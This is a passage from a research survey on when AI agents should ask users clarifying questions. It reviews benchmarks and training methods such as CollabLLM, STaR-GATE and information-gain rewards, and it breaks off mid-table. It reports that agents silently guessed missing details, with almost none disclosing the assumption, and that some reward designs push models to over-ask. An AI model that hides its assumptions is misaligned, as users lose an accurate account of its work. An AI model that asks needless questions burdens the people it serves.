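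The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, on the original task, on the ambiguous version, and on the ambiguous version when the agent could ask one question.

| Model | Column: original | Column: ambiguous | Column: one question | Metric: original | Metric: ambiguous | Metric: one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
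| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

When they didn't ask a question, the agents predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of runs. That alone doesn't show poor judgement, because the researchers had made the two columns almost impossible to tell apart, and even a perfect agent would have had to guess. It matters more that the agents made these assumptions silently. No model disclosed its guess to the user in more than 4% of its final answers, even though some had acknowledged the ambiguity while working.

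How well agents judged when to ask depended on the prompt and on what was missing. Under a prompt that discouraged unnecessary questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked questions on 94% of the tasks with two candidate columns and on none of the complete tasks, which is close to ideal. Under the same prompt, most agents rarely or never asked on the tasks with no metric. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked on 5% of them and GPT-5.4 on none. Agents asked more under a more permissive prompt, but many of their questions were about complete tasks. On the column tasks, 88% of Haiku's unnecessary questions were about style.

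An agent can see two oddly named columns, but it has nothing to look at when a metric is missing. This fits the suggestion by Huang and colleagues that competing readings are easier to notice than an absent fact. In AGENTABSTAIN, however, agents did better with missing details than with ambiguity. Averaged over the 17 models, they got both halves of a pair right 51% of the time when the instruction lacked a required detail, but only 39% of the time when the requested action was ambiguous. A tool that needs a date or an account number may make its absence obvious. If so, whether something in the agent's surroundings reveals the gap matters more than whether the gap is an ambiguity or an omission.

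Staying silent about the metric may also have been reasonable. GPT-5.4 chose a suitable objective in 72% of those runs without help, and asking raised its score by only 0.04, compared with 0.20 on the column tasks. By the calculation used earlier, asking about the metric is worthwhile only if the burden on the user is less than 0.04 on the same scale. For many users, a sentence stating the assumed metric would be better than a question. Stoisser and colleagues, however, hold that an agent should ask whenever the task has more than one plausible framing.

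### How well do agents question a client?

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues used a prompt that required agents to ask questions, the agents differed in what they asked about. The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and then asked only what they couldn't find there, about four questions per issue. Qwen 3 Coder got about as much information as Claude Sonnet 4 but asked 50% more questions. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that the person reporting a bug would not know, and Claude Haiku 3.5 asked three questions from a fixed template for every issue.

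*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured this kind of efficiency on 750 short programming problems. Each problem had three versions, one without the goal, one without technical requirements, and one with a vague term in place of a precise one. A fixed script answered the agents' questions. The best of the 11 agents, GPT-5-Coder, recovered 95% of the missing requirements. It needed 1.5 turns on average to settle each requirement it recovered, compared with 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. This average has to be read alongside the share of requirements recovered, because an agent that settled one easy point at once and missed everything else would look very efficient on turns alone.

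*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tests the most recent models on larger jobs. Its 100 tasks come from real software projects for which clients on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, had paid at least $4,000 each. The agent gets an incomplete request and a folder of materials. It can inspect the folder and ask a simulated client as many questions as it likes, but then has to write the software without further contact. To check whether the agent understood the requirements, the researchers also copy the conversation into a separate run and ask the agent there what the client wants. The run is separate so that these questions don't give hints to the agent that writes the code.

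| Model | Tasks that passed every test | Score on questions about the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57% | 78.1% |
| Qwen-3.8 Max | 55% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 49% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 73.2% |

With only 100 tasks, the margin of error is nine or ten percentage points either way, so the order of the top few models is uncertain. Models that understood the requirements better tended to deliver more working software.

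The researchers ran the full three-way comparison on two of the weaker models. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks with no client to ask, 49% after asking questions and 75% with the complete requirements. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 5%, 39% and 71%. Asking questions recovered 62% of what Luna lost to the missing requirements and 52% of what GLM lost. About half of Luna's 51 failures seem to come from incomplete information, since its pass rate rose by 26 points with the complete requirements. Nobody has run this comparison on GPT-6 Astra, so it isn't clear how many of its 33 failures better questions would have prevented.

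The agents seem to have stopped asking too soon. They could ask as many questions as they wanted, but by the end of a typical conversation they had learned the full details of only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model. Misunderstanding was much rarer. Once the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents later got it wrong in 3% to 6% of cases and gave a partial answer in another 2% to 15%. They may have been able to work out some of the requirements they never asked about from the folder, so some of the missing questions may have been unnecessary.

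These agents were tested under favourable conditions, since their instructions told them to ask about missing requirements and a client was always ready to reply. The benchmark therefore measures how well recent models ask when told to, but not how often they would ask unprompted.

### When should an agent ask?

A question is less useful once the agent has built on a wrong guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly a question's value falls. They prevented agents from asking questions on 84 underspecified tasks from LHAW and instead supplied the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps a fully informed agent would need. This let them measure the value of an answer separately from the agent's ability to ask for it.

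The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. The first two rows cover short office-style tasks that use online tools, from the MCP-Atlas benchmark. The other three cover software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
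| Tool use: data source | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Software: goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Software: data source | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Software: constraint | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On the tool-use tasks, agents that learned the goal early did almost as well as those that knew it from the start, but learning it 30% of the way through the task lost most of the benefit. Gulati and colleagues explain that these tasks are short and usually have one correct approach, so an agent that starts with the wrong one wastes most of its steps.

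In the software tasks, learning the goal even 90% of the way through raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than if it had never asked. Agents can usually rewrite code they have already written, which may be why late answers still help. The software figures may understate the effect of timing, because some of these repairs take a fully informed agent a single step, so all five answers arrive at the same moment. Each row covers only 18 to 31 task-model combinations, so small differences between neighbouring columns mean little.

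In another 300 sessions, agents did simulated office work with incomplete instructions and could decide when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Every task was missing information, so asking in about half of them is weak evidence that GPT-5.2 asks too often, although Gulati and colleagues call it an "over-clarifier". The tasks were so hard that supplying a missing goal at the start raised the success rate only from 12% to 20%, so better-timed questions could have improved it only a little.

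Li, Wang and colleagues used their freelance projects to compare agents that had to ask all their questions before writing any code with agents that could switch between asking and coding. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 49% of the tasks when it asked first and 26% when it could switch, and GLM-5.3 Flash passed 39% and 13%. They attribute the gap to new answers that keep changing the plan, which leads the agent to confuse its old assumptions with the current requirements. Agents that could switch also scored lower on questions about what the client wanted, which would also fit the simpler explanation that they may have asked less once they were free to start coding.

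The agents that asked first on the freelance projects could inspect the client's materials before and between their questions, but they could not start building. Their results therefore need not conflict with HIL-BENCH, where Claude found far fewer blockers when it had only the task description. Both results support reading the files, asking about whatever they leave open, and then writing the code. The Upwork conversations behind the freelance tasks follow a roughly similar course. In them, 69% of the requirements that clients left out of their first message came up in the first quarter of the exchange.

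## Can preference training value a question by the answer it leads to?

Preference labels on single replies can favour a finished answer over a useful question. To address this, several research groups have let the conversation continue, checked whether the final answer suits the user, and used the result to label the earlier choice between asking and answering. The main methods date from 2024 and early 2025 and were tested on small models, so their scores are outdated, but later work still builds on their design.

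### Labels from the end of the conversation

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, proposed getting each label from several annotators who may mean different things by the same request:

1. The model writes several candidate replies, including clarifying questions and a direct answer.
2. Each annotator responds to each question according to what they meant.
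3. The model uses the response to write a final answer, and the annotator checks whether it is the one they wanted.
4. Each candidate scores the share of annotators it ended up satisfying. In any pair, the higher-scoring candidate becomes the preferred reply, and if a question ties with a direct answer, the direct answer wins.

Suppose ten annotators ask a model to remove the duplicates from a customer file. Seven mean rows with the same email address, and three mean rows with the same name and postal address.

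| Candidate reply | Satisfied, of the 7 | Satisfied, of the 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A function that matches on email | 7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| "Same email address, or same name and postal address?" | 7 | 3 | 1.0 |
| "Are your customers businesses or households?" | 7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The answer to the last question doesn't help, so the model falls back on matching by email. The question about matching beats both other candidates. The function ties with the question about households and wins the tiebreak. DPO then trains the model on these pairs.

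The score also depends on how well the model can use the user's response. If it couldn't write a working name-and-address function, the question about matching would also score 0.7 and lose to the direct answer. That ranking is reasonable for a model that can't use the information, but it means poor coding can give a good question a bad label. This may happen often, since *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies answering after clarification as the remaining bottleneck in conversational question answering.

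Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated the annotators. They used about 65,000 questions from NQ-Open, the collection of Google searches that AmbigQA draws on, and created one simulated user for each distinct recorded answer. For each search, the model proposed six clarifying questions and one direct answer. The table shows F1 scores on 1,960 AmbigQA questions. F1 measures how well the answers given to the different users match the set of correct answers.

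| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn preference labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, labels from the final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, labels from the final answer | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Training on labels based on the final answer gave results 4 to 6 points better than training on single-turn labels, which came from an existing reward model. A separate model wrote the answers after each question, and merging the two models lowered performance by about 2 to 4 points.

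Asking also helped with unambiguous questions, on which Llama 3 scored 31.2 when it answered directly and 42.9 when it asked first. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find correct answers in general. But the simulated user sees the correct answer before responding, which could also explain the gain. The researchers threw out responses that contained the answer, but others could still hint at it. A real person looking something up usually doesn't know the answer, so can't give such hints. The comparison between kinds of labels is more reliable because every model that asked had the same simulated user, though labels based on the final answer may still favour questions that draw out hints.

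The models learned much less about when to ask. The Llama 2 version that could choose whether to ask did so for about 56% of the questions and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked equally often but at random. Its choices agreed with the human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

### What the tie rule leaves out

Giving ties to the direct answer stops training from rewarding questions that change nothing, like the one about households, but training can still reward questions that help very few people. If 99 out of 100 annotators meant the email reading, the question about matching would score 1.0 and the function 0.99, so the question would win and 99 people would have to answer it for the sake of one. By the earlier calculation, the question is worth asking only if c is less than 0.01(1 + L), but the tie rule treats c as barely above zero.

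The simulation makes the problem worse by counting every distinct answer equally. With one simulated user per reading, the email function would score 0.5 no matter how rare the other reading was.

About 90% of the NQ-Open training questions had only one recorded answer. With a single simulated user, a clarifying question beats a direct answer whenever the direct answer is wrong and the user's response leads to the right one. The preference label then rewards the model for asking when it lacks knowledge, even if the request is clear. This may be why the models were so poor at identifying ambiguous questions.

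Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, replaced the implicit cost with an explicit price:

reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words in the answer

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The prompt includes the values of α and β, so that a single model can learn to ask more when questions carry a smaller penalty. During training, α was 0, 2 or 20. For each request, the researchers averaged each strategy's reward over all the readings, so that a lucky guess wouldn't make a strategy look good. They then trained the model on the best strategy's most successful conversations.

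They tested this with Gemma 2 9B on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and documents. On the ambiguous questions, the trained model received an average reward of 54.3, compared with 45.5 for always asking and 42.4 for always answering directly. It asked about 43% of the ambiguous questions and 21% of the clear ones. The advantage was smaller on AmbigQA, where the trained model scored 6.6 and a model fine-tuned on direct answers scored 3.6.

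Stating the penalty for questions in the prompt wasn't enough without training. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked questions in 24% of conversations when there was no penalty and in 50% when each question lost 20 points. Berant and colleagues cite the earlier labelling method as a starting point but did not compare against it experimentally, so their results don't show how much the penalty improves on the tie rule. The penalty lets a developer choose c, which the tie rule does not.

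### Imitating the most useful questions

In *STaR-GATE*, Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024) trained a model on its own best questions, without pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Mistral 7B asks the questions, and a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, plays a user with a detailed persona, such as June, who is struggling to keep her Brooklyn bistro open. GPT-4 sees the persona and writes an ideal reply to the user's request, which might be for a book recommendation.

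In each round of training, Mistral has ten conversations for each of 12,500 combinations of request and persona, asking up to three questions per conversation. Of each ten, the method keeps the conversation that makes GPT-4's ideal reply most probable under the original Mistral model, and trains Mistral to ask the questions in it. This works for open-ended requests, where many replies could be good and a checker couldn't simply mark one as correct.

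After two rounds of training, the model's replies beat the original model's in 72% of GPT-4's comparisons. The figure fell to 65% and 62% when other models played the user. Much of the gain came from learning to use what the user had said, as well as from asking better questions. When the original model wrote the replies for both models' conversations, the trained model's questions led to the better reply in 57% of cases after two rounds and only 50% after three.

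A model trained only on the questions lost the ability to answer, so Andukuri and colleagues also trained it on its own final replies. When they used GPT-4's ideal replies instead, the model's answers included invented facts about the user, probably because GPT-4's replies drew on parts of the persona that had never come up in conversation.

Zhang, Knox and Choi tried a similar score, ranking questions by how probable each one made the correct answers. With all three models, this worked less well than checking whether the final answer was right (for Llama 2, 27.2 against 32.8). STaR-GATE can teach a model what to ask but not when to ask, because every training conversation contains at least one question and the method never compares asking with answering straight away.

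### Starting from conversations with labels

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses conversations that already show whether the assistant should ask or answer at each turn. In one example from the PACIFIC dataset, a user asks for a company's total liabilities, but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model trained by imitation gave the 2019 figure. A model trained with the paper's method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), asked which year the user meant and, once told 2018, gave the right number.

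ACT begins with pairs of replies. The preferred reply comes from the dataset, and Gemini Ultra writes a rejected one that does the opposite, answering where the assistant should ask or asking where it should answer. During training, the model also writes its own reply:

- If it asks when it should answer, or the reverse, its reply replaces the rejected one.
- If it makes the right choice, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. A good answer makes the whole exchange the preferred example, and a bad one makes it the rejected example.

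Chen and colleagues tested how well ACT worked with very little data, using Zephyr 7B. The table compares its F1 scores on PACIFIC, out of 100, with those of imitation and ordinary DPO. The DPO training used a larger Gemini model's replies as the preferred ones and a smaller one's as the rejected ones.

| Training conversations and measure | Imitation | Ordinary DPO | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50: choosing whether to ask | 69.0 | 59.4 | 82.2 |
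| 50: answers after a question | 43.5 | 35.6 | 57.2 |
| 250: choosing whether to ask | 86.9 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| 250: answers after a question | 56.7 | 57.4 | 62.0 |

ACT's advantage shrank with more data. On a set of database requests, imitating all 14,000 available conversations produced correct results 63% of the time, compared with 52% for ACT with 250 conversations.

In another test, removing the simulated conversations barely changed the score for choosing whether to ask (from 82.2 to 81.4) but lowered the score for answers after a question from 57.2 to 50.1. So in ACT, the model learns when to ask mostly from the dataset's labels, and the simulated conversations mainly teach it to use the user's response. Chen and colleagues call this reliance on labels the method's biggest limitation, because annotators can be wrong about when a question is necessary.

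### Scoring any reply by its later effects

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea from questions to any reply, including a draft or a suggestion. To score a reply, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation for up to two more turns, and they do this three times. The reply's reward is the average over the three continuations of

task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

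Task success might mean that the final code passes its tests. Tokens are the pieces of text that the user has to read or write, and λ sets the penalty for each. Another language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

In one example, a user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The function from the original model, Llama 3.1 8B, also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The trained model first asked about such choices, and the function it then wrote passed every test. A judge that rated only the immediate reply for helpfulness preferred the original model's function, while the look-ahead reward strongly favoured the questions.

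Wu and colleagues compared the trained model with the same Llama model prompted to ask questions. In simulated conversations, the trained model's code passed 13.0% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the prompted model, and it solved 16.5% of the maths problems, compared with 12.5%. The reported average improvement of 18.5% is relative, so it sounds larger than these differences. The researchers tested the idea more directly by training models to edit documents with different rewards, and the look-ahead reward worked better than rewards for the immediate reply.

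The interactivity score can reward a question that doesn't improve the answer. The judge's instructions describe a highly interactive assistant as one that "asks all relevant questions". Suppose two conversations about a clear coding request both end with correct code, but one includes an unnecessary question. If the question adds 100 tokens, the token penalty at the λ used for coding lowers the reward by 0.05. If the question also raises the interactivity score from 0.3 to 0.6, that conversation's total reward is 0.25 higher than the other's.

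The trained model asked for clarification too often on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short stories that it hadn't seen in training. It did so for about 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also for about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

### The trial with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also tested CollabLLM with 201 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with one of three anonymous assistants: the original Llama model, the same model with the prompt that encouraged questions, or CollabLLM.

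Fifty-seven percent of the people who used CollabLLM rated their document 9 or 10 out of 10, compared with 39% of those who used the original model. (The "17.6%" increase in satisfaction that the paper reports seems to be this difference, in percentage points.) CollabLLM users also spent 10.4% less time than people with the original model and 15.6% less than people with the prompted one, which often asked unnecessary questions. One participant praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of", while another complained of having to repeat information.

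This is much better evidence than a simulation, because real people found the questions worth their time. It has several limits, though. The participants rated their own documents, and the scale for rating the assistant during the conversation listed useful follow-up questions as a sign of good performance. Everyone had to exchange at least eight messages, so nobody could finish early if the assistant got the document right at once. Questions can also help people work out what they want from a piece of writing, while someone who needs a customer file cleaned up may have less patience for them. Finally, no group used a model trained on single-turn rewards, so the trial shows that the whole training package helped, but not whether the look-ahead reward was responsible.

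Changing that reward for a new field has had mixed results. *CollabSciReM* (2026) adapted it to scientific conversations, again starting from Llama 3.1 8B. On 20 two-turn questions, the model trained with the adapted reward scored 7.15 out of 10, compared with 7.02 for one trained with the original reward and 6.83 for the starting model. But on another benchmark, the adapted reward's model had an accuracy of 37%, below the starting model's 47%.

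### Knowing what users might mean

Each of these methods needs a record of what the user wanted, whether that is a list of answers, a persona, a labelled conversation or a finished document. If the record leaves out a possible interpretation of the request, the labels can count against the right question. Suppose nobody preparing the customer task thinks of matching on name and address. Every simulated user then wants the email version, which the direct answer provides. Asking about matching only ties with answering directly, and the tie-break favours the direct answer.

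False readings cause the opposite problem. Zhang, Knox and Choi based some of their example questions on answers that Llama 2 had guessed. For a search about whether the Red Army or the White Army won, the guesses included both armies. GPT-4 then wrote a question asking whether the user meant the Russian Civil War or a specific battle, which allowed either answer to be correct.

Some requests have no correct interpretation to record. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) give the example of judging essays by "originality", which could mean originality of ideas, style or structure. They point out that there is no ground truth against which to check a clarification of such a term, and that people may discover what they mean only after seeing it applied. A simulated user with a fixed answer can't reproduce that discovery.

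The simulations also take a lot of computing. The 2024 labelling method needs about 390,000 simulated responses and as many final answers to cover six candidate questions for each of 65,000 searches, even with one user per search. STaR-GATE runs 125,000 conversations in each round. In both cases, a single-turn reward model would only have to score the candidates.

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed by simulating the conversations once, before training starts. Their method, DialogGRPO, maps out the questions a model could ask and merges conversations that have revealed the same facts. Each question's reward combines the facts it brings out with the average quality of the answers it can lead to.

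The main tests used real requests to a commercial assistant, from which the researchers had removed information. When the user's goal was unclear, Qwen3.5-27B asked questions 2% of the time before training and 88% afterwards. When requests were complete, the trained model asked questions only 5% of the time, compared with 43% for the untrained model with a prompt encouraging questions. Training without the part of the reward based on later answers barely reduced how much the model learned per question (0.74 facts instead of 0.76), but it lowered the quality of the final answers from 0.64 to 0.58. The training carried over only partly to AmbigQA, where the share of ambiguous questions that the model asked about rose from 1% to 16%.

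## Can a question be rewarded for the information it brings?

A reward for the final result can fail to credit a good question. Suppose the model asks how to match customers, learns that the user means the same name and postal address, and then writes a function with a bug. The tests fail, and the question earns no more reward than a careless guess would have. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such attempts "honorable failures". It also reports how often every attempt in a group scored the same, which leaves group-relative training nothing to learn from the final result. Early in the training of Qwen2.5-7B, this happened in 31% of groups on collaborative coding tasks and in 76% on long customer-service tasks.

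One remedy is to score the question as soon as the user has answered it. The information-gain reward compares the probability that a model assigns to the user's true goal, G, before and after the exchange:

R = log P(G | conversation, question, answer) − log P(G | conversation)

Suppose the user wants rows matched on name and postal address, and the model gives that reading a probability of 0.3. If it asks about matching and gets a clear answer, the probability rises to 0.95, so R = ln(0.95/0.3) = 1.15. Asking whether the customers are businesses or households leaves the probability at 0.3, so R = 0. A misleading answer that lowered it to 0.1 would give R = −1.10. If the user instead wanted rows matched on email, the question about matching would raise the probability of that reading from 0.7 to 0.95 and earn only 0.31. The reward is largest when the model would otherwise have guessed wrong.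 A later bug in the code doesn't affect it.

### Training an agent's questions on information gain

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this reward to train a clarifier, a small model that works alongside a customer-service agent. After each of the agent's tool calls, the clarifier reads the conversation and either asks the user one question or does nothing. The tasks come from τ-bench, in which an agent handles online shop or airline requests from a simulated user who gradually reveals their goal.

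In these tasks the goal is a short passage of text. For example, one customer wants to exchange black synthetic sneakers in size 6 for gray leather ones in size 10, using a particular gift card. To estimate belief in this goal, the researchers run the passage through the clarifier itself and average the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the conversation and the tokens before it. The reward is the average with the question and answer included in the conversation minus the average without them.

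In the sneaker task, the average starts at −3.26. When the clarifier asks how the customer wants to pay, the customer gives the gift card number, the average rises to −2.62, and the reward is 0.65. When it asks whether the customer still wants the exchange, the customer repeats what the agent already knew, the average falls to −3.32, and the reward is −0.05. The reward for doing nothing is 0, so training favours silence over a redundant question.

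Averaging over tokens gives little reward for an answer that settles only one token. If a description of the customer-file task is 50 tokens long and only one token depends on the reading, raising that token's probability from 0.3 to 0.95 raises the average log-probability by only 1.15/50 ≈ 0.02. A gift card number takes up several tokens that nobody could guess, so the reward for learning it is far larger than the reward for learning the one word that decides what a program does.

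Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B as the clarifier at 2,676 points in conversations from the shop tasks. At each point it wrote several candidate questions, the simulated user answered them, and a variant of GRPO compared the rewards. The test used 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, which were unlike anything in training. The table shows the share of tasks completed with Qwen3-8B as the agent.

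| Clarifier | Shop | Airline | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 14.9% | 4.2 |
| Trained on another model's ratings of its questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 13.2% | 2.9 |
| Trained on the "after" probability alone | 15.6% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3% | 17.3% | 17.8% | 1.3 |
| None, but the user states the whole goal at the start | 20% | 16% | 18% | 0 |

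In the last row, the agent knew the whole goal and still completed only 18% of the tasks, so missing information explains few of its failures. The trained clarifier recovered nearly all of the small loss that missing information caused. It even beat the fully informed agent on the airline tasks. Deng and colleagues suggest that details are easier to use when they arrive one at a time, but the difference is less than one task in 50.

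The fourth row is harder to interpret. All the candidate questions at one point in a conversation share the same "before" probability, so subtracting it can't change their ranking, only how each question compares with silence. The poor result therefore probably comes from how the researchers scored silence in that version, or from chance.

With five agents, the trained clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3%, while the average with a larger untrained one, Qwen3-8B, was 23.0%. The gain is small, at fewer than three of the 50 airline tasks and fewer than two of the 115 shop tasks per agent, but it is more convincing because the airline and shop scores both rose for all five agents.

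### Adding a bonus for asking at the right time

An attempt with no question earns no information reward, so a model that rarely asks rarely earns that reward. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) addresses this with CIGAsk, a training method that has one reward for what the model asks and another for when it asks.

Its information reward differs from the clarifier's in two ways. The text whose probability it measures is the correct answer to the user's question, so nobody has to write out the user's goal for the scorer. And the scorer is a frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during reinforcement learning. The frozen copy reads the conversation once with the user's reply and once with the reply deleted but the model's question still in place. The difference is the counterfactual information gain, which credits a question only for what the reply added.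 The total reward is

F1 of the final answer + 0.3 × information gain + bonus

where F1, from 0 to 1, measures how far the words of the answer overlap with the correct one. A question that raised the probability of the correct answer from 0.3 to 0.95 would add 0.3 × 1.15 = 0.35. Training applies this part only to the question itself, and the other two parts to the whole attempt. The bonus depends on a human label for each request:

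| Request | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

Li and colleagues call the bonus asymmetric because the model gains nothing extra for not asking about a clear request. Group-relative training compares attempts at the same request, and the gap in bonus between asking and not asking is 0.6 on an ambiguous request but 0.3 on a clear one. The bonus therefore encourages questions about ambiguous requests more strongly than it discourages questions about clear ones.

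They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, while GPT-4o played a user who knew what the question meant but would not reveal the answer. The models first imitated about 1,300 example conversations, but they still never asked a question on PACIFIC, the financial dataset described earlier. The table shows what each part of the reward added for the 7B model on 1,952 PACIFIC questions, with F1 out of 100.

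| Reward | F1 | F1 when it asked | Asked, of the ambiguous | Asked, of the clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 68.3 | 65.7 | 9% | 4% |
| With information gain | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17% | 4% |
| With the bonus | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76% | 17% |
| With both | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87% | 26% |

Training with information gain but without the bonus produced useful questions, but far fewer than training with the bonus but without information gain, which produced less helpful ones. The first row matters for multi-turn rewards in general because scoring the result after the user replies made asking worthwhile, yet a model that began by never asking learned to ask questions on only 9% of the ambiguous requests.

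Some of these F1 differences may be due to chance, because each row comes from a single training run. When Li and colleagues varied the size of the bonus, F1 was 70.2 with a bonus of 0.1, 79.5 with 0.3 and 70.3 with 0.5. Two of those scores are below the 73.6 reached with no bonus. There is no obvious reason for a small bonus to be worse than none, so results probably vary by several points from run to run. The asking rates, 17% and 76%, are too far apart to be explained by this variation.

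The full reward also led to a lot of over-asking. Only 16% of PACIFIC's requests are ambiguous, so if a model asks about 87% of those and 26% of the rest, about three in five of its questions are about clear requests. The same method did much better with Gemma 2 9B, which asked about 81% of the ambiguous requests and 3% of the clear ones. Its F1 was 77.4, compared with 72.6 for the self-play method of Berant and colleagues on the same model, though the two tests were not set up identically.

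CIGAsk needs someone to label every training request as ambiguous or clear, and such labels can be wrong, as the corrections to AmbigQA showed. Li and colleagues also note that their simulated user was cooperative and that they tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

### Rewarding the final result instead

In *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to ask questions without measuring how much information those questions brought. They removed one fact from each of 1,368 grade-school maths problems to make a test called GSM-MC. In one example, Kylar wants 16 glasses and every second glass costs 60% of the full price, but the problem doesn't give that price. A model without the training assumed $10 and answered 128. A model that asks learns that a glass costs $5 and can work out the right answer, 64. A harder version, GSM-MCE, adds distracting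 details to 1,134 problems.

The main reward was 1 if the final answer was correct after any exchange with the simulated user, and 0 otherwise. To speed up training, the researchers added 0.5 for asking when a fact was missing and subtracted 0.5 for asking when the problem was complete. They knew which problems were incomplete because they had removed the facts themselves. The table shows the best result for each model, with the Qwen models in their reasoning mode.

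| Model | Correct, fact missing | Correct, fact missing and distractions | Asked, fact missing | Asked, problem complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2% → 74% | 0% → 41% | 1% → 97% | 0% → 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.2% → 74% | 0.1% → 48% | 0.4% → 96% | 0.1% → 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% → 86% | 14% → 49% | 58% → 99% | 0.1% → 5% |

These large gains carried over to harder problems from another source, where Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 60%. Accuracy on complete problems fell by about two percentage points for both Qwen models. The test counted an unnecessary question as a wrong answer, which could account for the whole drop.

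Any question earns the extra 0.5, however poor it is. On the problems with distractions, Qwen3-1.7B asked 93% of the time but answered only 41% correctly. When it asked and still answered wrongly, it may have requested the wrong fact or made an arithmetic mistake, and the bonus is the same in both cases. An information reward would give nothing for requesting the wrong fact and full credit for requesting the right one, even if the model then made an arithmetic mistake.

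It is also unclear how much the extra signals helped. Wang and colleagues report that training with them started at a higher reward and converged faster. But both versions started from the same model, so the difference in starting reward can only be the bonus that the signals add.

In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) deliberately keep information gain out of the reward. Their tasks come from conversations in a virtual shop, where a customer might ask "What size is that jacket?" with several jackets in view. The model can ask up to three questions about attributes such as brand, price or position. It gets +1 for naming the right object, −1 for naming a wrong one, and −0.1 for each question. A wrong answer scores 2 less than a right one, so by the earlier rule for when to ask, a question that would settle which object is meant raises the expected reward if the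 model is less than 95% sure of its answer.

The BACE system uses a language model trained to imitate an ideal questioner and does not train it further. The model drafts one question and one answer, and a small trained component chooses between them. This component takes as input the question's expected information gain and the number of objects still possible, and it uses the task reward to learn when asking is worthwhile. A question that narrows the list of possible objects without improving the final choice therefore lowers the reward by 0.1.

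| Method | Average reward | Right object after the right number of questions, two needed | The same, three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.486 | 2% | 2% |
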